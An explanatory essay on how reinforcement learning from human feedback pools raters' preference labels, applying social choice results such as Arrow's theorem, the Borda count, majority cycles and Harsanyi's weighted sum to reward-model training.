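# When One Rater Decides: Aggregating Graded Human Preference Labels

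## How preference labels are given and pooled

A preference label records which of two or more answers from a language model a person judged better. Developers collect these labels from groups of a few dozen to several thousand people, pool them, and train models on them to produce more of what people prefer. Social choice theory, which grew out of the mathematics of voting, is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one. Some of its best-known theorems show that any pooling method that meets a few reasonable-looking conditions lets one person decide the result. Can one person's labels likewise decide what a model trained on many people's labels learns?

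Preference labels are only part of what shapes a model today. Developers also train models to imitate good answers and, in mathematics or programming, reward answers that a program can verify (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). No program can verify that a story is engaging, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, name this as the kind of task where human feedback still matters. Model labels now do about as well as human labels in academic tests, according to Lambert, but the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

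### From two responses to a trained model

Developers usually use preference labels to shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that can already follow instructions, give it a prompt, draw two responses and show both to a rater, who marks the better one. The rater is usually a person but can be another language model. From many thousands of these labels, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any response to a prompt a single numerical score, so that the responses raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The original model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No rater needs to read the new responses, so whatever the reward model learned from the pooled labels also affects how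 the original model responds to prompts that nobody labelled.

Later projects copied the approach OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and all of them were used in training. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

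### Choices, strengths and scores

In the simplest kind of label, a rater picks the better of two responses. The rater can also say how much better it is, typically by choosing "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Alternatively, the rater can score each response separately, say from 1 to 5, and the preference is calculated from the scores. Strengths and scores are both graded preferences, meaning that they show how much better a response is as well as which one is better.

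Take three raters, Ana, Ben and Chloe, who read the same three responses to one prompt and score each from 0 to 10.

| Rater | Ranking, best first | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, C | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | B, C, A | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Chloe | C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Ana and Chloe both choose A if a developer asks only which response they prefer, but their labels differ if the developer asks how strongly they prefer it. Ana puts A one point ahead and would probably call it slightly better, while Chloe puts A five points ahead and gives B zero. Chloe may care more about the difference, or she may just use more of the scale.

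The formats do not convert reliably into one another. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had raters score both responses in a pair from 1 to 5 and also state which they preferred and how strongly. The gap in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. In early experiments, the team also converted score gaps into choices, but the resulting reward models were comparatively weak.

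Many developers discard the strength of the preference. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce each label to a chosen and a rejected response. Some published training methods do use the strength, but none has become standard.

### One loss for everybody's labels

To get from choices to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores. With r(A) for the reward model's score for A, the formula is

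P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three points gives 95 per cent. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each label costs the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to it, and the pooled loss is the sum of these costs over the whole dataset:

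Loss = sum over all labels of log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

If the reward model currently scores A one point above B, Ana's and Chloe's labels for A each have probability 0.731 and a loss of 0.313. Ben's label for B has probability 0.269 and a loss of 1.313. The total loss is 1.940 (the rounded parts sum to 1.939). The total is lowest, at 1.910, when A's lead is 0.69. The formula then gives A a two-thirds chance, which is A's share of the three labels.

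The sum doesn't show who gave which label. Ana's choice and Chloe's are two identical terms, so the fit would be the same if Ana had labelled the pair twice and Chloe not at all. A rater who gives more labels therefore contributes more terms. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) state the assumption behind this, which is that raters are interchangeable and conflicts between them are noise around one common truth. A two-thirds chance of choosing A fits three people who all waver between A and B and, equally well, two people who are sure of A and one who is sure of B.

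The reinforcement learning step can magnify a small gap in scores. Developers reward the model for high scores but penalize it for drifting from the starting model, and a number β sets the weight of that penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the solution that balances the two. The ideal trained model's probability for a response is the starting model's probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.1, A's lead of 0.69 multiplies the odds of A against B by about a thousand. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, the ideal trained model would almost never write B, although one rater in three preferred it. Actual training only approximates this solution, but Halpern and colleagues also conclude from it that seemingly minor pooling errors in the reward model can grow large in the model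 people use.

Rafailov and colleagues also used the equation to eliminate the separate reward model. Since the scores determine the ideal trained model, the equation can be solved in reverse to find which scores would have produced a given trained model. The score of a response is then β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for the response to the starting model's, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the shared term cancels. Substituting this expression into the pooled loss gives a loss that depends on the language model alone. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this loss, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones without reinforcement learning. The labels and the sum over them are unchanged, which is why *A Survey of Reinforcement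 Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that DPO inherits the aggregation problem.

### An aggregation rule that nobody chose

In social choice theory, a profile is the full list of all raters' preferences, such as the three rankings in the table. An aggregation rule is a function that turns every possible profile into one preference, called the pooled preference. (The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* uses the older term, social welfare function.) Adding up points is an aggregation rule, and so is always using Ana's ranking, regardless of Ben's and Chloe's.

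Fitting a reward model also pools labels. It turns them into a single set of scores, and the pooled preference favours whichever response scores higher. This settles disagreements in one particular way, even if the engineers don't think of it as a vote. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call the pooling implicit and "rather intransparent or flawed". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends the point to every training objective built on preferences.

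Reward scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss rank responses as the Borda count does, at least in an idealised setting. Halpern and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons among a fixed set of responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score. The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, scores each option by how many others it beats in each rater's ranking, summed over raters. It favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate.

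Other rules would have given other answers. Conitzer and colleagues construct an example in which 23 voters rank three options and the Borda count puts C first. On the same 23 ballots, instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which follows the majority preference between each pair of options and drops the narrowest majority when they conflict, puts B first.

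If all raters apply the same standard and differ only through lapses of attention, reward modelling is measurement and has little to do with voting, because pooling cancels out the lapses and leaves no real conflict to resolve. The InstructGPT data give some support to the idea that raters share a standard. The raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the left-out group with 69.6 per cent accuracy, against 72.4 per cent for the groups that had supplied the training labels. But these figures don't show how much of the remaining disagreement was carelessness and how much was a real difference in taste. Where tastes do differ, training with this loss still produces a single set of scores.

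Real labels also don't form a complete profile. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) contrast textbook elections, where voters rank every candidate, with preference labelling, where each rater sees a small subset of the possible responses and only a few raters see any given response. A reward model must also score responses that did not exist when the raters did their work. Dai and Fleisig therefore define the voting rule for this setting as a function from any prompt and response to a number representing the population's assessment of that response. Theorems about aggregation rules assume complete profiles, so applying them to a trained model is to that extent an idealisation.

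### Majorities that run in a circle

Developers can also settle disagreements before training. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair of responses and discard the margin, so two labels against one count as much as three against none. This is hard to fault on a single pair, but it can go wrong with three responses, as it does for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

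Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Social choice theorists call this a majority cycle, or the Condorcet paradox. Each rater's own ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. The cycle depends only on the rankings, not on the scores in the table.

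A reward model cannot reproduce such a cycle because its scores are numbers. If r(A) is greater than r(B) and r(B) is greater than r(C), then r(A) is greater than r(C), even though Ben and Chloe both prefer C to A. The pooled preference must therefore leave out at least one of the three majority preferences. All three majorities are the same size, so the aggregation rule must use something other than the number of raters to determine which. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem shows how few rules can meet some modest-sounding conditions.

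## Arrow's theorem and the dictator it produces

Condorcet and Borda each examined particular voting methods. Arrow instead listed properties that any aggregation rule might reasonably have and asked which rules have all of them. In the standard modern version of his theorem, every rule with four such properties has a dictator, one rater whose strict preferences always prevail.

### Four conditions

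The theorem applies to a finite number of raters and a fixed set of at least three options. Each rater ranks all the options, with ties allowed. The conditions, as listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), are these:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile. There are 13 ways to rank three options with ties allowed, so three raters have 13³ = 2,197 possible profiles, and the rule must handle them all.
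- Ordering: the pooled preference is complete and transitive. It compares every two options, and if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Weak Pareto: if every rater strictly prefers A to B, the pooled preference puts A strictly above B.
- Independence: if every rater has the same preference between A and B in two profiles, the pooled preference between A and B is the same in both.

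A dictator is a rater whose strict preference between any two options is also the pooled preference in every profile. Arrow proved that any rule meeting all four conditions has a dictator. Most textbooks add a fifth condition, that there is no dictator, and present the theorem as an impossibility because no rule meets all five.

Majority voting meets all four conditions and has no dictator when there are only two options. With three, it fails the ordering condition because some profiles produce a cycle like the one among Ana, Ben and Chloe.

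### From a winning group to a single rater

A standard proof of Arrow's theorem relies on the idea of a decisive group of raters. A group is decisive for A over B if A ranks above B whenever every member strictly prefers A, whatever the other raters think. It is almost decisive if A ranks above B when every member prefers A and every other rater prefers B. An almost decisive group might not be decisive, because a perverse rule could stop ranking A above B once some outsiders also preferred A. The first half of the proof rules this out.

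Suppose a group is almost decisive for A over B. Take a profile in which its members all rank A above B and B above C, and everyone else puts B above both A and C. The outsiders may have any preference between A and C. The pooled preference puts A above B, because the group is almost decisive for that pair. It puts B above C by weak Pareto, because every rater prefers B to C. By transitivity, it puts A above C. This holds whatever the outsiders prefer between A and C, and by independence no other preferences affect the pooled ranking of that pair. So the group is decisive for A over C in every profile.

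The same argument works for the first option in the pair. Let the members rank C, A, B, and let everyone else put both B and C above A, with any preference between B and C. Then C is above A by weak Pareto, and A is above B because the group is decisive for A over B, so C is above B. The group is therefore decisive for C over B.

A group that wins one pair can thus replace either option with a third and still win. By repeating this step, it can win every pair. For example, power over A against C gives power over B against C, which gives power over B against A. A group that is almost decisive for one pair is therefore decisive for all pairs.

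The second half of the proof shrinks the decisive group. By weak Pareto, all the raters together are decisive. Suppose Ana and Ben are decisive as a pair. Consider the rankings that produced the majority cycle: Ana has A, B, C, Ben has B, C, A, and Chloe has C, A, B. Ana and Ben both prefer B to C, so B comes out above C. Since the pooled preference is complete, either A is above C or C is at least as high as A.

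If A is above C, Ana has prevailed over Ben and Chloe, who both prefer C. She is therefore almost decisive for A over C, and so decisive for all pairs. If A is not above C, then C is at least level with A, and since B is above C, B must also be above A. Only Ben prefers B to A, so he is decisive for all pairs. So either Ana or Ben is decisive without the other.

The same argument works if Ana and Ben stand for two halves of a larger decisive group and Chloe stands for everyone outside it. Any decisive group with two or more members therefore contains a smaller decisive group. Because the number of raters is finite, repeated splitting ends with a decisive group of one rater, who is the dictator.

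The proof relies mostly on independence. Each step establishes a result for a single invented profile, and independence extends that result to all the others.

### A dictator before the first label

The aggregation rule determines which rater is the dictator before anyone labels anything, although the proof doesn't specify who it is. If she prefers one option to another, the group ranking must match her preference in every profile, even when all the other raters disagree. Their preferences can affect the ranking of two options only when she is indifferent between them.

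A pivotal rater has much less power than a dictator. A rater is pivotal if changing her vote would change the result, given how the others voted. In the majority vote between A and B, Ana and Chloe outvote Ben, so either of them could reverse the result by switching. In the vote between B and C, only Ana and Ben are pivotal. Other rankings would have made other raters pivotal.

A rater can also agree with every pooled preference in one dataset without being a dictator. The economist Aanund Hylland pointed out that such a person may simply "be on the winning side on all issues". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Zelig, a man with no preferences of his own who adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always win. He meets the formal definition of a dictator because no profile in which he disagrees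 with both other members can arise, yet he controls nothing. The definition captures real power only if the domain is unrestricted or close to it.

### What reward-model training gives up

Pooled Bradley–Terry training has no dictator if every rater labels every pair once. Suppose Ana were the dictator. If she prefers A to B and Chloe prefers B to A, the reward model would have to score A above B. If Ana and Chloe then exchange all their labels, the reward model would have to score B above A. But the loss doesn't depend on who gave each label, so the exchange leaves the scores unchanged. The same argument rules out every other rater.

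Arrow's theorem therefore implies that such training must fail at least one of the four conditions. The loss accepts any set of labels, even contradictory ones, so the domain is unrestricted. Scores are numbers, so the result is always an ordering. Weak Pareto also holds if training can give each response any score, so the condition that fails must be independence.

The Borda count illustrates the failure. With three options, it gives two points for first place and one for second. Three of five raters keep the ranking A, B, C throughout, and the other two change where they rank C.

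| Three raters | Two raters | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| A, B, C | B, A, C | 8 | 7 | 0 |

B is ahead in the first profile and A is ahead in the second, although no rater changed their preference between A and B. In both profiles, three raters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A.

A short calculation shows why Bradley–Terry training ranks responses as the Borda count does. At the lowest point of the loss, a tiny change to any one score no longer reduces the total. With n labels on every pair, this gives one equation for each response X:

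n × (sum over every other response Y of P(X preferred to Y)) = number of labels that X won

The left side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for X, and the right side is its Borda count. If X has a higher score than Z, the formula gives X a better than even chance of beating Z, and a better chance than Z of beating any other response. X therefore has more predicted wins than Z, and so a higher Borda count. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, credit the result to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

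For the first profile, solving the equations gives scores of 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B leads by about 0.3, even though a majority of raters put A first. The second profile differs only in two raters' opinions of C, but C now loses every comparison, so its score keeps falling as training continues, while A's lead over B approaches 0.41. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that wrote A and B equally often, the ideal trained model would write B about 21 times as often as A in the first case, and A about 58 times as often as B in the second.

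The result requires both a free score for each response and an equal number of labels on each pair. If some pairs have more labels than others, predicted wins still match actual wins, but the ranking need not follow the Borda count. This is because a response can collect more wins just by appearing more often.

A useful reward model could hardly satisfy independence anyway. Raters never label most pairs of responses that a language model might write. Independence, applied to labels, would require the pooled preference for an unlabeled pair to stay the same whatever the raters said about other pairs. The reward model could then learn nothing about new responses from old labels.

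Independence does offer some protection against strategic voting. In the example above, two raters whose honest ranking was B, A, C could make B win by claiming to rank B, C, A. They would gain nothing from this under a rule that ignored C when comparing A with B.

Real raters may also disagree in fewer ways than unrestricted domain allows. Suppose they judge three responses only by length, and each rater has a favourite length and likes a response less the further it is from that length. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such raters, majority voting always gives an ordering. The winner is the response preferred by the median rater, whose favourite length is in the middle when all the raters' favourites are put in order. She isn't a dictator, because if the raters' tastes changed, someone else could be in the middle. If raters' disagreements were all of this kind, developers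 could keep independence and still avoid a dictator.

### Does the theorem limit human feedback?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. Raters rank possible exchanges with a model, and a voting rule combines their rankings. Mishra lists weak Pareto, independence, transitivity and the absence of a dictator as conditions, and implicitly assumes unrestricted domain. Because no rule satisfies all these conditions, Mishra concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training AI systems that respects democratic norms by treating each rater equally. Mishra adds in a footnote that the absence of a dictator is a weak safeguard, since a rule that gave all the power to two raters would satisfy it.

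Mishra's conclusion doesn't quite follow. Equal treatment of raters isn't one of Arrow's conditions, and the Borda count provides it. If the independence condition is dropped, no rule is unique, because many rules treat raters equally and respect their unanimous preferences. This arguably strengthens Mishra's practical proposal that developers disclose their voting rule in each model's documentation, since the available rules can give different results from the same labels.

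Conitzer and colleagues conclude from Arrow's theorem that avoiding dictators requires weakening independence and letting preferences about other options affect the comparison of A with B. Relaxing the ordering condition instead doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard studied rules that require only strict pooled preferences, not ties, to be transitive. He found that if such rules keep Arrow's other requirements, they give power to a group of oligarchs. The pooled preference follows the oligarchs whenever they all agree, and each of them can block a strict preference against her own.

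Dai and Fleisig warn against what they call a naive interpretation of Arrow's theorem, that democracy based on direct public input is untenable. They argue that the conditions worth having depend on the decision. They also rewrite some conditions for reward models. Their version of unanimity covers responses that nobody labelled and people who labelled nothing. If everyone in the population values one response above another by more than some margin, the reward model's scores must also differ by more than that margin. Meeting this condition depends on how well the reward model generalises as well as how it combines people's labels, so a rule could satisfy weak Pareto on the training labels and still fail it.

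Mishra also relies on a theorem by Amartya Sen that requires neither independence nor transitivity, so giving up independence does not avoid it. Sen proved that no rule can respect every unanimous preference and also give each of two people a protected pair, meaning two options between which that person's own preference decides. Mishra infers that RLHF cannot protect the private preferences of more than one rater.

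The paper's example of Sen's theorem doesn't produce the conflict. Two raters compare three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and a neutral one. The first rater ranks them neutral, fascist, not fascist, and has the final say between "neutral" and "fascist". The second ranks them not fascist, neutral, fascist, and has the final say between "not fascist" and "neutral". The second rater's ranking is consistent with both of these protected choices and with the only preference the raters share, "neutral" over "fascist". The conflict would appear if the second rater ranked them fascist, not fascist, neutral. Both raters would then prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", but the protected choices would put "not fascist" above "neutral" and "neutral" above "fascist". Sen's theorem is sound, but it doesn't imply a dictator. Ordinary pooled training avoids the conflict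 because it gives no rater the final say on any pair.

### When training overrides a majority, or everybody

Even without a dictator, training can produce results that most raters would reject. Social choice theorists call a rule pairwise majority consistent if it returns the majority ranking whenever the majority preferences form one. Bradley–Terry training with free scores lacks this property, as the first profile in the table shows. Majorities of three to two prefer A to B and A to C, and everyone prefers B to C, so the majority ranking is A, B, C, but B gets the highest score.

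Ge and colleagues show that weak Pareto can also fail if the reward model is linear. In a linear model, a list of numbers called features describes each response, and the score is a weighted sum of the features, with weights learned in training. A large reward model is linear in this sense if the developer holds the network's internal representation of text fixed and trains only the last layer.

A scaled-down version of their construction needs four responses with two features each: A has (2, 1), B has (1, 1), C has (0, 0), and D is a near copy of C with (−0.001, 0.0005). Three raters give the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 4, so they rank A, B, D, C. Two raters give the first feature a weight of −1 and ignore the second, so they rank D, C, B, A. All five prefer D to C. Bradley–Terry training on all their comparisons gives weights of about 0.20 and 0.10, which rank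 C above D.

The raters agree about D for opposite reasons. Three like that it has more of the second feature, while the other two like that it lacks the first. The same weights must fit every comparison, and the much larger differences between A, B and C determine them.

Ge and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any of a broad family of convex losses, even if every rater supplies a complete ranking. They describe their results as theoretical. Their example relies on two almost identical responses and a model with two features, whereas large language models represent text with thousands, so it does not show that the violation is common.

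They also construct a linear rule that satisfies both weak Pareto and pairwise majority consistency. It builds on the Copeland rule, which ranks each option by how many others it beats in majority votes. The new rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the options that a linear model can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. A later study, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), presents another algorithm for linear rewards. That algorithm violated the two conditions less often than linear Bradley–Terry training did.

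Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well if it fails such basic tests. Because a second label on each pair would double the labelling cost, they assume that every pair of responses has exactly one label. They prove that Bradley–Terry training is then pairwise majority consistent. It also gives the highest score to any response that beats all the others. With one label per pair, the number of labels a response wins equals the number of other responses it beats, so the Borda count and the Copeland rule coincide.

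Every "majority" in the theorem consists of one rater, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds. If three people in five prefer A to B but the developer happens to ask one of the other two, the recorded majority is for B. The theorem guarantees that training follows the labels, but does not guarantee that the labels reflect what most raters think.

Training can rank two responses against the only label that compares them. Suppose that label favours A over B, but B beats C and D, both of which beat A, and C beats D. B then has two wins to A's one, and training scores B above A. Xiao and colleagues accept that weak Pareto can fail under their assumption, and give a three-response cycle as an example.

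One recommendation for pairs with several labels is to take a majority vote first and train on the result. With complete rankings and free scores, this makes the reward model follow the Copeland rule, which satisfies weak Pareto and pairwise majority consistency. In the five-rater example, it restores A to first place. However, the Copeland rule still violates independence. Ana, Ben and Chloe's rankings tie all three responses with one win each. If Ben changes his ranking from B, C, A to B, A, C, then A has two wins and moves above B, although no rater has changed their preference between A and B.

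### Sampled raters

Arrow's theorem applies to a fixed list of raters, whereas a preference dataset is closer to a sample from a population. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) adapts the theorem to this case. Each item in Qiu's dataset pairs a random issue, such as a prompt, with one random person's ranking of the possible outcomes. The aggregation rule receives the rankings but not the identities of the people who gave them.

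That is enough to exclude a dictator. Qiu proves that no such rule lets any group smaller than half the population dictate. In Arrow's theorem, a rule can satisfy the other conditions by accepting a dictator. Since no dictator is possible here, the other conditions must conflict with one another. Qiu shows that, for three or more outcomes, no rule can satisfy versions of weak Pareto and independence together with convergence. Convergence requires the rule to settle on one order of two outcomes in large samples, unless the population is evenly split between them.

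This first theorem assumes that the rule may return any combination of rankings across issues. A trained language model may not be able to produce every combination, since its treatment of one prompt affects its treatment of others. Qiu's second theorem therefore allows for restrictions on which combinations are permitted. An order of two outcomes is privileged if changing a permitted result to that order always gives another permitted result. The impossibility still holds, under somewhat stronger versions of independence and convergence, whenever the privileged orders for some issue form a loop through at least three outcomes.

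When each issue has only two outcomes, independence is trivially satisfied. Qiu finds that majority voting works well in this case and, with a large enough sample, comes close to maximising agreement with the population. Many preference datasets show raters only two responses per prompt, but the trained model can write any number of different responses to the same prompt, and its reward model has to rank them all.

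### Where a dictator can still appear

Arrow's theorem does not imply that pooled reward-model training has a dictator. It would if developers required independence, kept the other conditions and collected only rankings or choices. Scores can carry more information than Arrow's framework allows, and the theorem does not apply to some rules that use them.

A dictator can also arise in a more ordinary way, from how developers assign the work. The contractors for InstructGPT, for example, each ranked several responses to a prompt at a time. If only one contractor ranks a prompt's responses, and the reward model can give each of them any score, training on that prompt alone reproduces her ranking, whatever the other contractors would have preferred. For those responses she is a dictator in Arrow's full sense, chosen by the developer before she read them. Her power is limited to that prompt only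 if other contractors rank the responses to the other prompts. Their labels can also change the scores for her prompt's responses, because one reward model learns from all the prompts together.

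## Scores that say how much better one response is

People often claim that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to scores, because it is about rankings. Adding up Ana, Ben and Chloe's scores seems to support them. A gets 15 points, B 11 and C 19, which gives the order C, A, B and removes the cycle. Addition produces an ordering for every possible set of scores, and a response that every rater scores above another gets the higher total. The comparison between A and B depends only on their scores, and no rater is a dictator, because the others' scores can outweigh hers. Brandl and Brandt (2017) confirm in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that rules of this kind can satisfy both independence and the Pareto condition, provided that independence takes account of the scores' actual values.

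But a total treats one point from Ana as equal to one point from Chloe. Whether scores avoid Arrow's theorem depends on whether treating them as equal is justified.

### What a score measures

The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales describe the same temperatures with different zeros and units. The zero and unit behind Ana's scores of 6, 5 and 4 may be just as arbitrary, in which case she could have expressed the same opinion with 60, 50 and 40, or with 9, 7 and 5. Her scores would still show her ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps between responses. Chloe's scores, for example, show that C is as far above A as A is above B, whatever zero and unit she uses. But the scores wouldn't show that Chloe's five-point gap is bigger than Ana's one-point gap, because the two raters' units may differ.

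On this reading, the three raters' scores add little to their rankings, because all three put their middle response exactly halfway between their best and worst. They differ only in how they rank the responses, and a developer learns nothing from Chloe's use of the whole scale.

Economists usually define such gaps using gambles, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a rater is indifferent between getting A for certain and a coin toss between B and C, then A lies halfway between B and C for her. If her choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways, we can assign each response a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Her choices determine these utilities once we choose a zero and a unit.

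### How the dictator returns

In 1970, Amartya Sen extended Arrow's theorem to scores. He kept Arrow's conditions and added that the pooled preference must not change when a rater changes only the zero or unit of her scale. Under these conditions, one rater is again a dictator.

Two profiles show why. In the first, Ana gives A 6 and B 5. In the second, she gives A 10 and B 0, which looks like a much stronger preference. By independence, changing her score for C in the first profile to 6 doesn't affect how A compares with B. Her scores for A, B and C are then 6, 5 and 6. Multiplying them by 10 and subtracting 50 gives 10, 0 and 10. This changes only her zero and unit, so the pooled preference stays the same. Ana now gives A and B the same scores as in the second profile, and by independence her opinion of C in that profile doesn't affect how A compares with B.

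The same steps work for every rater and for any two pairs of scores in the same order. To turn scores p and q into p′ and q′, multiply by (p′ − q′)/(p − q), which is positive, and then add or subtract a constant. If a rater scores both responses equally, adding or subtracting a constant is enough. The pooled preference between A and B must therefore be the same in any two profiles where each rater ranks A and B the same way in both. This is Arrow's original independence condition, so his theorem applies. Using a scale with fixed ends doesn't avoid this result, since every number in Ana's example lies between 0 and 10.

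The information is lost because comparing two of a rater's gaps takes three responses, and independence allows only two at a time. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, show that rules of this kind can use only rankings if each rater has a separate zero and unit. They also state a version of the theorem with a continuity condition, under which small changes in scores cannot cause large changes in the pooled ranking. In that version, the pooled preference matches one rater's preference completely, including her ties.

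Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved a related theorem in 1977, which Brandl and Brandt describe. In it, both the raters and the group have preferences among gambles over a fixed set of options. This suits language models, because a trained model gives each response some probability and is in that sense a gamble over responses. Independence here means that, for a set of options of any size, the group's preferences among gambles over that set depend only on the raters' preferences among those gambles. A rule can therefore use the relative sizes of a rater's gaps between options when there are three, but with only two, gambles add nothing to the ranking, since anyone who prefers A to B wants a higher chance of A.

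Kalai and Schmeidler showed that, with at least four options and a unanimity condition, the pooled preference must exactly match one rater's, in both the ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps between options. They also assumed a form of continuity, but Hylland (*Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, 1980) pointed out that the theorem holds without it.

Paul Samuelson had conjectured as much in 1967, though he was dismissive of graded preferences himself. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) quotes his joke that the economist Dennis Robertson could almost make people believe in "such absurd things as cardinal utility".

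A different impossibility also remains when people have utilities, which are more detailed than rankings. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) concerns rules for pooling people's preferences through representatives. No such rule can meet the paper's consistency condition along with weak Pareto and equal treatment of people and of options.

Brandl and Brandt find one exception for preferences among gambles. If every rater divides the responses into two classes, acceptable and unacceptable, then counting approvals satisfies Arrow's conditions and treats raters equally. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels appear to fit this description. But if Ana has three levels of preference, she must decide whether to approve of A alone or of both A and B, and the label doesn't show where she set her threshold for approval.

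### Making one rater's points comparable with another's

Arrow deliberately left strength of preference out of his framework. He wrote that it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, nothing determines how strong one person's preference must be to offset another person's opposite preference. A developer who adds raters' scores assumes that the strengths of different people's preferences can be compared.

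One weaker assumption than a fully shared scale is that a 5 means the same from every rater, but the gap between a 4 and a 5 need not equal the gap between a 5 and a 6. Averages would then be meaningless, but a rule could still compare the lowest score that each response received, which is 4 for A and C and 0 for B. According to Blackorby and Bossert, any continuous rule that uses only such levels, satisfies weak Pareto and treats raters equally must rank responses by the score in one fixed position, such as the lowest or the highest. They call this a positional dictatorship, although no single rater has the power. In this example, the lowest score came from Ben for A, Chloe for B and Ana for C.

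Raters' scores can be added only if they use the same unit, but they don't need the same zero point. If Chloe added 100 to all her scores, every total would rise by 100 and the order would stay the same. If Ana multiplied all her scores by 10, the totals would become 69 for A, 56 for B and 55 for C. The pooled order would then match Ana's own ranking, although her opinions hadn't changed.

If raters' scores share a zero as well as a unit, adding the scores is the only possible rule under a few more conditions. Blackorby and Bossert credit this result to Eric Maskin. There must be at least three raters, and the rule must be continuous and treat all raters equally. If no rater scores A below B and at least one scores A higher, the rule must rank A above B. The scores of raters who are indifferent between two responses must not affect how the rule ranks those two.

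### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 also leads to sums, but without assuming at the start that raters' scores are comparable. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, sets out its premises. Each rater's preferences among gambles fit the theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The pooled preferences do too. And if every rater is indifferent between two gambles, the pooled preference is indifferent between them as well. From these premises Harsanyi derived that the pooled utility is a weighted sum of the raters' utilities, plus a constant. For the three raters, with weights a, b and c and a constant k:

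pooled utility of a response = a × Ana's utility + b × Ben's utility + c × Chloe's utility + k

The third premise implies that the pooled utility of a gamble depends only on the utilities the raters give it. Each rater's utility for a coin toss between two gambles is halfway between that rater's utilities for the two gambles. The pooled utility of the coin toss must also be halfway between the pooled utilities of the two gambles. The same averaging holds for all other odds, and only a weighted sum of the raters' utilities plus a constant averages in this way.

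The theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that they may be chosen arbitrarily, and the choice can determine the final order. If the scores of Ana, Ben and Chloe are their utilities, equal weights give Chloe's order. Weights of 10 for Ana and 1 for each of the others give Ana's order, as if she had multiplied her scores by 10. Weights of 10 for Ben and 1 for each of the others give totals of 51 for A, 65 for B and 64 for C, which is Ben's order. All three results are consistent with Harsanyi's premises.

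Sen also objected that the theorem covers only one profile, so the weights could change whenever anyone's preferences changed. Mongin answers this with a version that covers many profiles and adds an independence condition. The weights are then the same in every profile, and they are all positive if the pooled preference favours any gamble that some raters prefer and none opposes. However, this version uses the actual values of raters' utilities, so it assumes the comparability that Sen's theorem rules out. A positive weight can also be tiny, and equal weights require a further assumption that the raters count equally.

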